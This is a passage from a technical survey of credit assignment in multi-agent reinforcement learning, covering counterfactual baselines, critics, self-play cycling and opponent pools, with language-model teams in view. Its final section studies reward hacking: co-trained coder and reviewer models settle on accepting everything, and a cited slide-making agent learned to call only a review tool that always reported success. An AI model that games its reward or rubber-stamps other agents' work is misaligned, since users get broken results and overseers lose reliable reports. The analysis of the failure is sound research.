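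| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 31 | 30 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1,022 | 511 |

With ten agents, the group mean reduces the number of matches needed by one in 1,023. The counterfactual baseline halves the number needed, but each extra agent still roughly doubles it. When success requires every agent to act well at once, partial rewards or a better starting policy will help more than a better baseline.

COMA builds on difference rewards, which compare the team's reward with the reward it would have received if one agent had taken a default action. Computing this difference requires a simulator and a sensible default. Foerster and colleagues replaced the simulator with a centralised critic, which is used only during training and has access to the whole state and every agent's action. The critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs a value for each action the remaining agent could take.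 With five agents and ten actions each, it needs ten outputs, whereas a separate output for every joint action would require 100,000.

"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" tests COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controls one unit and sees only that unit's surroundings. The table gives average win rates over 35 training runs. A local critic receives only its own agent's observations. The middle column shows results for a method that uses a centralised critic but subtracts the average value of the state, much as a group baseline subtracts the average reward for a prompt.

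| Units on each side | Local critic | Centralised critic, state average | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56% | 83% | 87% |
| 5 marines | 58% | 71% | 81% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 76% | 82% |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 19% | 39% | 47% |

The counterfactual baseline added seven points on average, though the 95% intervals overlap in three of the four battles. Switching from a local critic to a centralised one added about 20 points, but the centralised critic also had information about the whole map.

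### What a baseline can and cannot remove

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, split the variance of an agent's gradient estimate $g$ into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[g \mid s]\big)}_{\text{state}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\mathbf{a}^{-i}}(\mathbb{E}[g \mid s, \mathbf{a}^{-i}])\big]}_{\text{other agents' actions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{a^i}(g \mid s, \mathbf{a}^{-i})\big]}_{\text{own action}}$$

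A baseline can change only the last part. Once the state and the other agents' actions are fixed, the baseline is a constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the average of $g$ that appears in the first two parts.

The two-agent game illustrates this. The agent's push towards A is its advantage if it chose A and minus its advantage if it chose B. Whatever the baseline, the push averages 0.5 when the partner chooses A and 0 when the partner chooses B, so the partner's choice always contributes 0.0625 to the variance of the push.

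| Baseline | Variance from the partner's choice | Variance from the agent's own choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| Group mean | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

In this game, COMA removes all the variance that a baseline can remove, which is half of what the group mean leaves. The result is quite different if ten agents again choose between A and B but the team earns one point for every A. The group mean then leaves a variance of 2.25 in an agent's push, all of it caused by its nine teammates. The counterfactual baseline reduces this to zero, because the teammates' points appear in both the reward and the baseline and cancel.

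In matching pennies, the counterfactual baseline is no better than the group mean. If the opponent shows heads, the matching player wins 1 with heads and loses 1 with tails, which average to a baseline of 0. The baseline is also 0 if the opponent shows tails, so it always equals the group mean. The opponent's choice reverses which action is better, and no baseline can remove that effect. Conditioning on other players' actions therefore helps most when those actions raise or lower the reward without changing which of the agent's actions is best.

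COMA's baseline is not always the best one available. Kuba and colleagues derive the baseline with the lowest gradient variance:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a^i}\big[Q(s, \mathbf{a})\, \|\nabla_\theta \log \pi^i(a^i)\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{a^i}\big[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi^i(a^i)\|^2\big]}$$

The optimal baseline averages the same values as COMA's but gives more weight to actions that cause large parameter changes, which are usually the rare ones. In one numerical example, an agent chooses among three actions worth 2, 1 and 100, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. COMA's baseline is 11.7 and the optimal baseline is about 43.7. The optimal baseline lowers the gradient variance from 1,015 to 673, even though it more than doubles the average squared advantage, from about 870 to 1,890.

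Calculating the exact optimal baseline requires the norm of the full gradient for every possible action. Kuba and colleagues use an approximation that needs less computation because it is based only on the policy's final layer. With it, the standard deviation of the gradient norm fell by two-thirds on one StarCraft map and by 9% in a simulated robot with six agents.

### Why a centralised critic can add noise

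Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) prove in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that exact centralised and exact local critics give the same expected gradient, but that the centralised critic's gradient is at least as noisy. At first sight, the result about noise contradicts the argument for COMA.

In the two-agent game, an exact local critic values A at 0.5 and B at 0 whatever the partner did, because it averages over the partner's choices. The agent's average value is 0.25, so its advantage is always +0.25 for A and −0.25 for B. The average squared advantage is 0.0625, half of COMA's, and the push towards A is 0.25 in every match, so it has zero variance. A centralised critic values A at 1 or 0 depending on the partner's action, and that variation passes into the update.

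COMA's baseline lowers the variance to 0.0625, from 0.125 with a centralised critic that subtracts the state's average value. An exact local critic would bring it to zero, because it also replaces the reward for this particular pair of actions with an average over the partner's actions. Kuba and colleagues bound how far the variance of the other two methods can exceed that of an exact local critic. With $n$ agents, the bound for a centralised critic is proportional to $n-1$, while the bound for COMA does not depend on $n$.

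All these results assume that the critics are exact. A local critic makes the policy's updates less noisy, but its own updates are noisier, so it is harder to train. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a breakfast game in which cereal earns 3 if the partner picks milk and 0 if the partner picks vodka. A centralised critic is trained on the same reward every time a given pair comes up, so it can learn that reward from a few matches. A local critic is trained on a reward for cereal that is sometimes 3 and sometimes 0, and has to learn an average that changes whenever the partner's policy does.

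In their experiments, the two kinds of critic performed about equally well on most tasks. Local critics did better on some, including one that requires agents to catch a moving target together, and their lead on that task grew with the size of the map. Centralized critics did better in the StarCraft results, perhaps because COMA's critic saw the whole map. But Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that critics based on the true state can add both bias and variance compared with critics based on the agents' histories.

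Neither kind of critic helps agents escape a poor convention. In the Climb Game, two agents earn 11 if both choose action 1, but lose 30 if one chooses action 1 and the other action 2. Against a partner that chooses among three actions at random, action 1 earns −6.3 on average and action 3 earns 3.7. Lyu and colleagues found that agents with either critic settled on action 3, which earns 5 when both choose it. A group mean or COMA's baseline would not help, because neither changes the expected gradient.

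### From single moves to whole messages

Many of these methods do not transfer directly to language models. Lowe and colleagues proposed MADDPG, which trains a centralised critic for each agent and adjusts the agent's action in the direction the critic predicts will raise its reward. Separate critics allow the agents to have opposing rewards. In a task where one agent tells another which landmark to approach, agents trained with MADDPG reached the target 84% of the time, compared with 14% for REINFORCE. But the method needs actions that can change by small amounts, such as a steering angle, and sentences can't be adjusted this way. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), MADDPG is no longer widely used, but many researchers have adopted its centralised critic.

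A different obstacle for COMA is that its baseline averages the values of all the agent's possible actions, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ ten-token messages. Foerster and colleagues suggest estimating the average from samples when actions are continuous, and the same approach works for text. The trainer draws several messages from the same context, and each message's baseline is the average reward of the others. This is a leave-one-out group baseline with the other agents' earlier messages held fixed. AT-GRPO also compares messages drawn from the same context, but it scores them before the episode ends.

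COMA's agents act simultaneously, so the trainer can vary one agent's action and hold the others fixed. Most language-model agents take turns, so later replies depend on the message being varied. The trainer can keep the messages before it but has to generate the later ones again, because keeping the old replies would bias the gradient.

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called C3. For each message, C3 samples alternatives from the same context, lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one, and compares the average rewards. In the main experiment, a "Reasoner" writes a plan and an "Actor" writes the solution. The trainer samples two plans for each problem and four solutions for each plan.

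Suppose three of the four solutions are correct after plan 1 and one of the four is correct after plan 2:

| Message | Advantage with the mean of all eight rewards | Advantage in C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | +0.25 on average | +0.50 |
| Plan 2 | −0.25 on average | −0.50 |
| Correct solution after plan 1 | +0.50 | +0.33 |
| Wrong solution after plan 1 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Correct solution after plan 2 | +0.50 | +1.00 |
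| Wrong solution after plan 2 | −0.50 | −0.33 |

C3 gives more credit for solving the problem despite a poor plan and more blame for failing with a good one. The plans' advantages are larger only because C3 leaves each plan's own rewards out of its baseline, which doubles the advantages when there are two plans. C3 also averages four solutions per plan, which divides the noise from the Actor by four. No baseline can remove this noise, but an exact local critic would avoid it by predicting each plan's expected reward instead of sampling solutions.

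The estimate is unbiased only if the trainer can restore the situation exactly. This is easy when agents read only recorded text, and Chen and colleagues extend it to tools and memory if the record includes everything that could affect the continuation. The trainer can rerun a random component, but it cannot restore a changed website or an unrecorded database. Foerster and colleagues had to rely on a critic partly because StarCraft did not let them return to an arbitrary position. Returning is often easy in text games, and the method does not require players to share a reward, so a trainer could also use it to continue a negotiation against the same frozen opponent.

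### Comparisons with group baselines and learned critics

Chen and colleagues compared C3 with MAGRPO, which uses a group baseline, and MAPPO, which uses a learned centralised critic. All three trained the same two-agent team from Qwen3-4B with eight rollouts per problem. The table gives average accuracy over five training seeds, with answers limited to 512 tokens:

| Method | Source of the baseline | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
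|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | Learned critic | 69.3% | 3.3% | 95.3% | 92.9% |
| MAGRPO | Group of whole rollouts | 74.5% | 5.3% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| C3 | Messages in the same context | 82.8% | 8.0% | 96.3% | 93.4% |

C3's lead of 8.3 points on MATH500 is large compared with the variation between seeds, which was under one point. On the two easier benchmarks, CMATH and GSM8K, C3 scored about the same as MAGRPO. Its lead on AIME is less than one problem out of 30.

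The group baseline did better than the learned critic on all four benchmarks, but MAGRPO became unstable late in training with a limit of 2,048 tokens. In that setting, C3 improved on the starting model by an average of 2.3 points over four benchmarks and MAPPO by 1.2, but each result comes from a single trained model.

The comparison supports C3 over MAGRPO, but MAGRPO may be easy to beat, since ordinary GRPO usually outscored it in Zhong and colleagues' tests. A comparison with AT-GRPO would show whether playing alternatives to the end is worth generating the extra text.

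C3 avoids generating some of that text by reusing the plans. Two plans and eight solutions make 10 messages, while eight separate rollouts of a two-agent team make 16. With the longer limit, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO.

Chen and colleagues also tested the learned critic's predictions directly, which is rarely possible in other environments. They estimated the value of each alternative message from 16 fresh continuations and checked how well other methods reproduced the resulting ranking. C3, with four continuations, had a rank correlation of 0.69. Two independent sets of 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so there was little room to do better. A critic trained on C3's rollouts needs no extra continuations when the trainer uses it, but its correlation was only 0.29, and training it on four times as many rollouts did not close the gap.

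Long text may be part of the reason, because a critic has to reconstruct the state of the task and what other agents know from long histories, as *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) points out. Work on such critics continues, and *History Matters* (2026) describes two versions of CoLLM, one with a centralised critic and one with decentralised critics. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes LLM-MCA, in which a language model reads the whole interaction and assesses each agent's contribution in words. This resembles the coach in MAPPA and replaces a numerical prediction with a judgement that may also be wrong.

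A counterfactual that takes less computation is to remove an agent and see how the outcome changes. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses this approach in CCPO and passes the resulting credit to GRPO or a similar method. The paper reports frequent improvements for two-agent teams, though the gains vary across models and datasets.

Chen and colleagues call this kind of credit biased because it measures the value of having the agent at all, not the value of a particular message. The error is the same for every message the agent might have written in that context, so it only adds noise, as a badly chosen baseline would, unless the trainer then compares credit between agents. The noise can be considerable. For example, if a program needs both functions to pass its tests, removing either one always gives a reward of zero, and subtracting zero is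 the same as having no baseline.

Running every alternative to the end becomes harder as the sequence of messages gets longer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists C3 as the only method in its collection that estimates counterfactual credit for individual messages, and gives the growing amount of compute C3 needs as the main limitation. Eight rollouts spread over five messages provide fewer than two alternatives per message on average, which is too few to compare alternatives at every message.

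Even with a fixed number of continuations per message, the rankings can become unreliable as the chain of agents gets longer. Chen and colleagues sampled four alternatives for the first message in several untrained teams, continued each one four times, and checked whether two halves of the continuations ranked the alternatives in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.64 for two agents, 0.15 for a chain of five and 0.01 for a chain of ten. From the two-agent team to the ten-agent chain, the noise variance roughly doubled, from 0.023 to 0.049, while the variance of the alternatives' true values fell from 0.077 to 0.003. At these variances, the ten-agent chain would need about a hundred continuations per alternative in each half, instead of two, to match the two-agent team's reliability.

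Length is not the only cause, since a four-turn workflow scored 0.46 and a three-agent chain scored only 0.16. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only reads the problem, and its wording has little effect on the final answer.

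## Opponents that change between updates

A baseline makes the policy gradient less noisy, but the gradient only shows how to do better against the co-players' current policies. If the co-players are also learning, a policy can follow even an exact gradient forever without converging.

### Rock-paper-scissors with one shared policy

Suppose one policy plays both sides of rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. It currently plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Against this mixture, paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25 on average, scissors earns −0.25 and rock earns 0. The gradient therefore shifts probability from scissors to paper. Once paper is common, scissors becomes the best reply, and once scissors is common, rock does. The policy circles the Nash equilibrium, where it would play each move a third of the time.

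To see how the circle changes in size, let $\delta$ be the list of differences between the policy's three probabilities and one third, and let $A$ be the payoff table. The policy has one adjustable number (a logit) for each move, and a softmax converts these numbers into probabilities. A policy-gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta\,\pi(a)\,u(a)$ to the logit of move $a$, where $u(a)$ is the move's average reward. Close to the equilibrium, this gives

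$$\delta_{\text{new}} = \delta + \frac{\eta}{9}A\delta$$

In this game $A\delta$ is always at right angles to $\delta$ and $\sqrt{3}$ times as long, so by Pythagoras

$$\|\delta_{\text{new}}\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2\left(1 + \frac{\eta^2}{27}\right)$$

Every step moves the policy further from the equilibrium. With a learning rate of 1 and a policy that starts with slightly too much rock, the path looks like this:

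| Updates | Most common move | Excess over one third |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rock | 1.0 points |
| 11 | Paper | 1.2 points |
| 22 | Scissors | 1.5 points |
| 33 | Rock | 1.8 points |

The distance grows by 82% per circle. A learning rate of 0.1 reduces the growth to 6%, but each circle then takes about 330 updates. The path would form a closed loop only if the steps were infinitely small.

Such loops are common in zero-sum games. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of learning methods called "follow the regularized leader", in the limit of infinitely small steps. It shows that if the game has an equilibrium that uses every move, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the players use different methods from the family. Ordinary policy gradient is not in the family,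 but *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that it also cycles in rock-paper-scissors.

With finite steps, methods in this family move away from the equilibrium. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) credits Bailey and Piliouras with the proof and explains that this happens because a step along the tangent of a circle ends outside the circle. The paper studies players who update in turn, which produces cycles instead of outward spirals. Players that share a single policy can't take turns, because each update changes both at once.

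Cycling also requires agents whose interests conflict. When all agents receive the same reward, they are all updated to increase the same expected reward, and small enough steps do increase it. Liu and colleagues, who developed MAGRPO, warn that methods with separate rewards for each agent lack convergence guarantees because the agents update at the same time.

### A better baseline follows the same path

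At each update, the gradient treats the opponent as fixed, so subtracting a valid baseline, such as a role mean or a counterfactual baseline, does not change the expected gradient. In rock-paper-scissors self-play, the expected reward is always zero, so an exact role baseline would change nothing. A baseline that conditions on the opponent's simultaneous move would reduce the noise, but the policy would follow the outward spiral more closely. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.82 here, makes each step longer. With a learning rate of 1, this would raise the growth per circle from 82% to about 108%.

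Although the policy keeps changing, its average over time may settle. A learner has no regret if its average shortfall against the best single move in hindsight shrinks to zero. When two such learners play a zero-sum game, their average policies converge to a Nash equilibrium. For a language model, playing the average policy means keeping old checkpoints and drawing one at random for each match, not averaging their weights.

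Ordinary policy gradient does not have this guarantee. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with uneven payoffs, Hennes and colleagues found that even its time-averaged policy did not converge to the equilibrium. They attribute this to the factor $\pi(a)$ in the logit update, which multiplies the update for each move by the probability of playing it. For a move played 1% of the time, that factor is 0.01. A policy that has nearly stopped playing a move is therefore slow to return to it when the opponent changes.

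The NeuRD paper demonstrates this in matching pennies against an opponent that plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner also has a useless third move that forfeits the round. Its total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds under policy gradient but stays constant under Hedge, a standard no-regret method. NeuRD removes the factor $\pi(a)$ from the policy-gradient update. *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (2018) reports similar behaviour for another variant, regret policy gradient, which circles the equilibrium while its average converges.

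Removing the factor is easy when the learner can evaluate every move. But a language model learns from sampled responses, so the trainer would have to divide each update by the probability of the response. A long message has a tiny probability, so the updates would probably be too noisy to use.

### Rewards from opponents that no longer exist

The calculation so far assumes that every reward comes from a match against the current opponent. Many training systems are asynchronous, meaning that some machines play matches while others update the model. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides the resulting lag into what builds up while a rollout is generated and what builds up while the rollout waits to be used.

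GRPO corrects for old rollouts using the ratio of the learner's new probabilities to its old ones, but it doesn't correct for changes in the opponent's probabilities. Suppose the learner plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, both in the recorded matches and now, so its ratio is always 1. The opponent played 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors in the recorded matches, but now plays 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors.

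| Learner's move | Average reward in recorded matches | Average reward now |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | +0.4 |
| Paper | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Scissors | −0.4 | 0 |

Training on the recorded matches favours paper, which is now the worst move. Grouping matches by opponent version would give each group an accurate baseline, but the model would still learn to beat the old versions.

The direct correction is to weight each match by the opponent's probability ratio too. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) did this for teams of StarCraft units that learn from stored experience, in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In the example, the weights are 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for matches against rock, 1 for paper and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for scissors. Paper's weighted average is then $0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} - 0.2 \times 3 = -0.4$, the correct value.

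In self-play the trainer can calculate these weights, because the opponent is a copy of its own model, but their variance is a problem. In the example, 100 weighted matches are worth about 48 fresh ones. If a match had five such moves, their weights would multiply, and 100 recorded matches would be worth fewer than three fresh ones. Foerster and colleagues note that limiting the weights reduces the variance but introduces bias, and that the correction is only approximate when agents see different parts of the state. Their alternative is to give the learned value function the age of each piece of data as an input, which a group mean cannot take.

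*Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026) describes the same difficulty in cooperative teams. In a simulated network of 196 traffic junctions, learning collapsed when all the agents' ratios were multiplied together, but worked normally with separate ratios. The paper recommends separate ratios and claims that the joint ratio has no benefit. The joint ratio does have a benefit when opponents are stale, since only the opponent's ratio gives the move "paper" the right sign in the example, but this correction may be too noisy to be worth making.

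A version of this problem arises even with a single agent. *COPC* (2026) points out that a token can have the right probability ratio but the wrong advantage, because an older version of the model wrote the text that followed. Its method uses a critic and also reweights the later prediction errors, and the paper reports gains even when the data are 64 updates old. In a game, the text that follows includes the opponent's replies, so a similar method would need to reweight those too.

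A simpler remedy is to discard old data. The method in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* rejects the stalest rollouts, and on mathematics problems it improved validation scores while keeping most of the speed of asynchronous training. In games, this would remove data from old opponents as well as from old versions of the learner. But long matches take longer to generate, so the filter could remove them more often than short ones. Because the learner's moves affect how long a match lasts, this selection could bias the gradient.

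Old opponents also make the spiral grow faster, because the best reply to an earlier policy points partly away from the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors with a learning rate of 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium grows by 6% per circle when the opponent is the current policy, and more than triples when the opponent is always the copy from ten updates earlier.

In *Beyond Successful Play*, the run that made 300 updates without new matches did not improve steadily across its six saved checkpoints. The final checkpoint averaged −1.5 points as seeker and −0.3 as hider against ToM2, one of the test opponents. No otherwise identical run used fresh matches, so it's unclear how much stale data contributed to these results.

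### Pools of past checkpoints

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes self-play as two nested loops, an inner loop that trains a policy and an outer loop that chooses its opponents. A baseline affects only the inner loop, so fixing cycling requires changing either the choice of opponents or the objective. Nie and colleagues' exploitability reward changes the objective by removing the opponent, but it needs a full payoff table.

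The most common change to the outer loop is to draw opponents from a pool of past checkpoints. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) draws one opponent at the start of each episode, choosing the latest checkpoint with a fixed probability and otherwise picking evenly among the older ones. Lowering that probability adds variety but makes the learner focus less on its newest opponent. In the racing system of *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the pool grows to about 55 checkpoints, with recent ones drawn more often. The system also has a separate league of fixed opponents, including four that learned only to minimise lap time and do not take opponents into account.

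An opponent pool has to go back far enough to cover a full cycle of strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, checkpoints from a full cycle together play each move about a third of the time, so no reply does well against them. Checkpoints from only the last few updates all favour similar moves, so playing them is much like playing a delayed copy of the policy. A long pool makes the opponents steadier, but the newest policy may still be easy to beat.

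The pool also widens the spread of rewards within a group. Suppose the learner meets its latest checkpoint half the time and one of four older ones otherwise. It beats the latest 50% of the time and the others 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If every rollout draws its own opponent, differences between opponents account for about 9% of the reward variance. Sharing one opponent per group removes this variance within the group, but raises the share of groups whose eight rollouts all win or all lose from 2.4% to 8.8%.

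Very weak opponents cause most of that waste. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the same problem with sampling evenly from past policies, and describes prioritised sampling, which favours more challenging opponents. If the trainer samples the four older checkpoints in proportion to how often the learner loses to them, the share of unanimous groups falls to 5.4%. Dividing by the group's standard deviation partly undoes the effect of prioritised sampling, because it gives extra weight to lopsided match-ups.

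Pools do not always beat plain self-play. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared the two in a card game, using a small policy trained with PPO instead of a language model:

| Training opponents | Win rate against Random | Against Greedy | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Past checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |

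The paper's explanation is that older checkpoints make mistakes the learner can already exploit, so playing against them wastes part of a limited training budget, though a pool might help in a longer run. The test players, Random, Greedy and Smart, are fixed and don't learn to exploit a policy's weaknesses, so a pool might make a policy harder to exploit without improving its win rates against them. The agent in the *Generals.io* paper also trained only against the current policy and reached superhuman play.

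Little research has measured whether language models benefit more from training against a pool of opponents than from plain self-play. SPIRAL and MARSHAL compared self-play with training against fixed opponents, and self-play did better. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct against opponents ranging from random players to a tree search with 1,000 simulations per move, and self-play again gave the largest gain. None of these studies tested whether adding older checkpoints would have helped.

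### Fictitious play and response oracles

In fictitious play, each new policy is the best reply to the average of all the opponent's past play. If rock-paper-scissors starts with one rock and ties are broken in favour of switching moves, the replies are two papers, three scissors, three rocks, three papers and so on. The average approaches equal shares of the three moves. However, the latest policy always plays a single move, so an opponent who knew that move would win every game.

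*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that fictitious play converges only in certain classes of games. The best-known class is two-player zero-sum games, for which Julia Robinson proved convergence in 1951. Later work found games with partly shared interests in which fictitious play cycles forever. The guarantee also assumes exact best replies, while a few GRPO updates give a reply only slightly better than the previous one. Drawing opponents evenly from the whole history also puts many weak opponents into the groups.

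*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) applies fictitious play without changing any weights. A language model reads a summary of the opponent's past policies, then writes a policy in words for its seat. The convergence proof doesn't apply here because a written summary isn't a probability mixture and the model's answer may not be the best reply.

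Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) choose the mixture more carefully. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the loop in its prompt for a model to improve PSRO. The trainer plays all the policies against one another to fill in a payoff table, uses the table to calculate a mixture of the policies, trains a best response to that mixture and adds it to the set. A common choice of mixture is the equilibrium of the payoff table.

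If the loop starts with only rock, the best reply is paper. The equilibrium of a game with only rock and paper is to always play paper, so the next addition is scissors. With all three moves available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can beat it. In any finite two-player zero-sum game, the loop ends at a Nash equilibrium if every best reply is exact.

The mixture of opponents stays fixed while the trainer finds the next best reply, but the opponent still varies from match to match. Against an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors, the result of a learner that always plays rock depends entirely on which opponent is drawn. If every match in a group used the same opponent, all the results in that group would be the same, so the learner would have to keep trying other moves to get any training signal.

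Each new policy requires its own training run. Ten policies also form 45 pairings. Playing 100 matches per pairing takes 4,500 matches and still leaves a standard error of about five percentage points on a win rate near 50%. Several language-model versions therefore avoid training weights. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes each best reply as a program, and in a version described in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), the policies are prompts. Neither uses a group baseline, because the model's weights do not change.

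### Penalising distance from a reference policy

Regularisation leaves the opponent as the current policy and changes the reward. The trainer subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, so that move $a$ earns

$$u(a) - \tau\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is different from the regularisers that Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied, which smooth the response to accumulated rewards but do not stop the cycling. Here each update also pulls the policy back towards the reference.

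In rock-paper-scissors, if the reference plays each move a third of the time, a penalty of 0.1 is enough to reverse the spiral. With a learning rate of 1, the distance from the equilibrium falls by 37% per circle instead of growing by 82%. But that reference is already the equilibrium. Now suppose it plays 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, so that an opponent playing paper would earn 0.25 per game against it:

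| Penalty | Rock | Paper | Scissors | What the best reply earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 32.1% | 22.1% | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 33.8% | 35.3% | 30.9% | 0.03 |

Training settles at these policies. The strong penalty stops the cycling but hardly improves on the reference. The weak penalty brings the policy close to the equilibrium, but training needs smaller steps to be stable. A trainer can also make the settled policy the new reference and train again. With a penalty of 0.1, each repetition brings the policy about six times closer to the equilibrium.

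With the penalty, a two-player zero-sum game written as a payoff table has exactly one equilibrium, and suitable learning methods converge to it. Convergence is not guaranteed when the policy is a neural network, although the *Generals.io* paper cites a single regularised policy-gradient learner that reached superhuman play in Stratego. Games that are not zero-sum may have several equilibria, and the penalty does not ensure that training finds a good one.

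Regularisation changes the group least of the remedies here. All rollouts can face the current policy, so regularisation adds no variation in opponent strength, and GRPO usually applies the penalty separately from the group's rewards. Many trainers already include such a penalty to preserve the model's language. It may also reduce cycling, but it penalises changes in wording as well as strategy. A message of several hundred words may contain only one strategic choice, and a penalty strong enough to stabilise that choice could also prevent useful changes in the text.

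### Frozen opponents in social deduction games

Zhang and colleagues avoided cycling between opponents by training only one side. In their October 2026 study of social deduction games, the model first controls one player, and fixed pretrained language models control the others. The trainer varies the player's role from game to game. It is unclear whether one GRPO group can mix roles, because a group only has to come from "the same or comparable" conditions.

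Training was still unstable when wins and losses were the only reward. It went best on Secret Hitler, with an average reward of 0.61 and a final reward of 0.63. Reward on Avalon rose from 0.23 to 0.39, while reward on Werewolf ended far below its peak. The opponents never changed, so their learning cannot have caused the instability. Sparse rewards and differences between roles are more likely causes.

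A second experiment in Avalon kept the model's role fixed. The model improved clearly as the Assassin, who can win at the end by identifying a hidden player called Merlin. Its results stayed noisy as Merlin, Servant and Minion, so mixing roles can't fully explain the noise. The Assassin's reward depends largely on one guess, while the rewards for the other roles depend on many statements and votes by several players.

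Rewards for specific skills worked more reliably. In four runs with different seeds, a reward for identifying the wolves raised performance by 15 to 36 percentage points. Using such rewards to train all the players on one side together worked well in six-player Werewolf. It also raised the win rate from about 10% to at least 95% in the nine-player game, and from near zero to 65–75% in Avalon. Although the teammates were learning at the same time, they shared an objective, so they lacked the opposing incentives that make opponents cycle.

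Evaluators who did not know which model had played also preferred the trained one. On a five-point scale, its average rating for overall value was 2.52, compared with 1.43 for the original. The paper says invited human participants gave the ratings, but it also refers to an "evaluator model family", so it is unclear whether a language model gave some of them.

The trained villagers won most of their games against each of the nine models that played the wolves in testing, so they had not learned to beat only one opponent. But all nine models were fixed, and none had learned to exploit these villagers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that opposing agents that learn simultaneously could escalate or cycle. Freezing the trained villagers and training a new team of wolves against them would directly test whether they can be exploited.

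## Co-trained agents that settle on approving each other

Training opponents against each other can produce cycles, because one side's gain is the other's loss. When both models get more reward by agreeing, training can instead settle on behaviour that earns high reward without completing the task. Suppose one model writes code, another reviews it, and both get a reward of 1 if the reviewer accepts the code and 0 if it rejects it. Once the reviewer accepts everything, neither model can increase its reward by changing only its own behaviour, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is degenerate because the designer wanted working code, but both models get full reward whether or not the code works.

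### One dissenter in a group of eight

A group in which all eight rollouts end in acceptance gives no gradient, like any unanimous group. The reviewer still samples its verdicts, so a rejection turns up now and then. With seven acceptances and one rejection, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331:

| Verdict | GRPO | Mean-only | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acceptance (reward 1) | +0.38 | +0.125 | +0.14 |
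| The rejection (reward 0) | −2.65 | −0.875 | −1.00 |
| The rejection, if it earned 0.9 | −2.65 | −0.0875 | −0.10 |

All three estimators make the rejection less likely, even if the reviewer found a real bug. A reviewer that rejects 1% of the time produces a unanimous group 92% of the time, and these groups leave the pattern of approval unchanged. Nearly all the other groups contain a single rejection, which training then discourages, strengthening the pattern.

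Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size, as with the lone success in *Rufus-Air*. In the last row, the dissenter gets $-\sqrt{7}$, or −2.65, either way. In groups of two, any difference in reward gives advantages of +1 and −1. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes a slide-making agent, trained with two rollouts per group, that ended up calling only a review tool that always reported success. Each successful step earned a bonus of 0.01. The paper lists three suspected causes (the two-rollout advantage, the bonus and the absence of a KL penalty) but does not separate their effects.

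### What comes from the reward and what comes from the group

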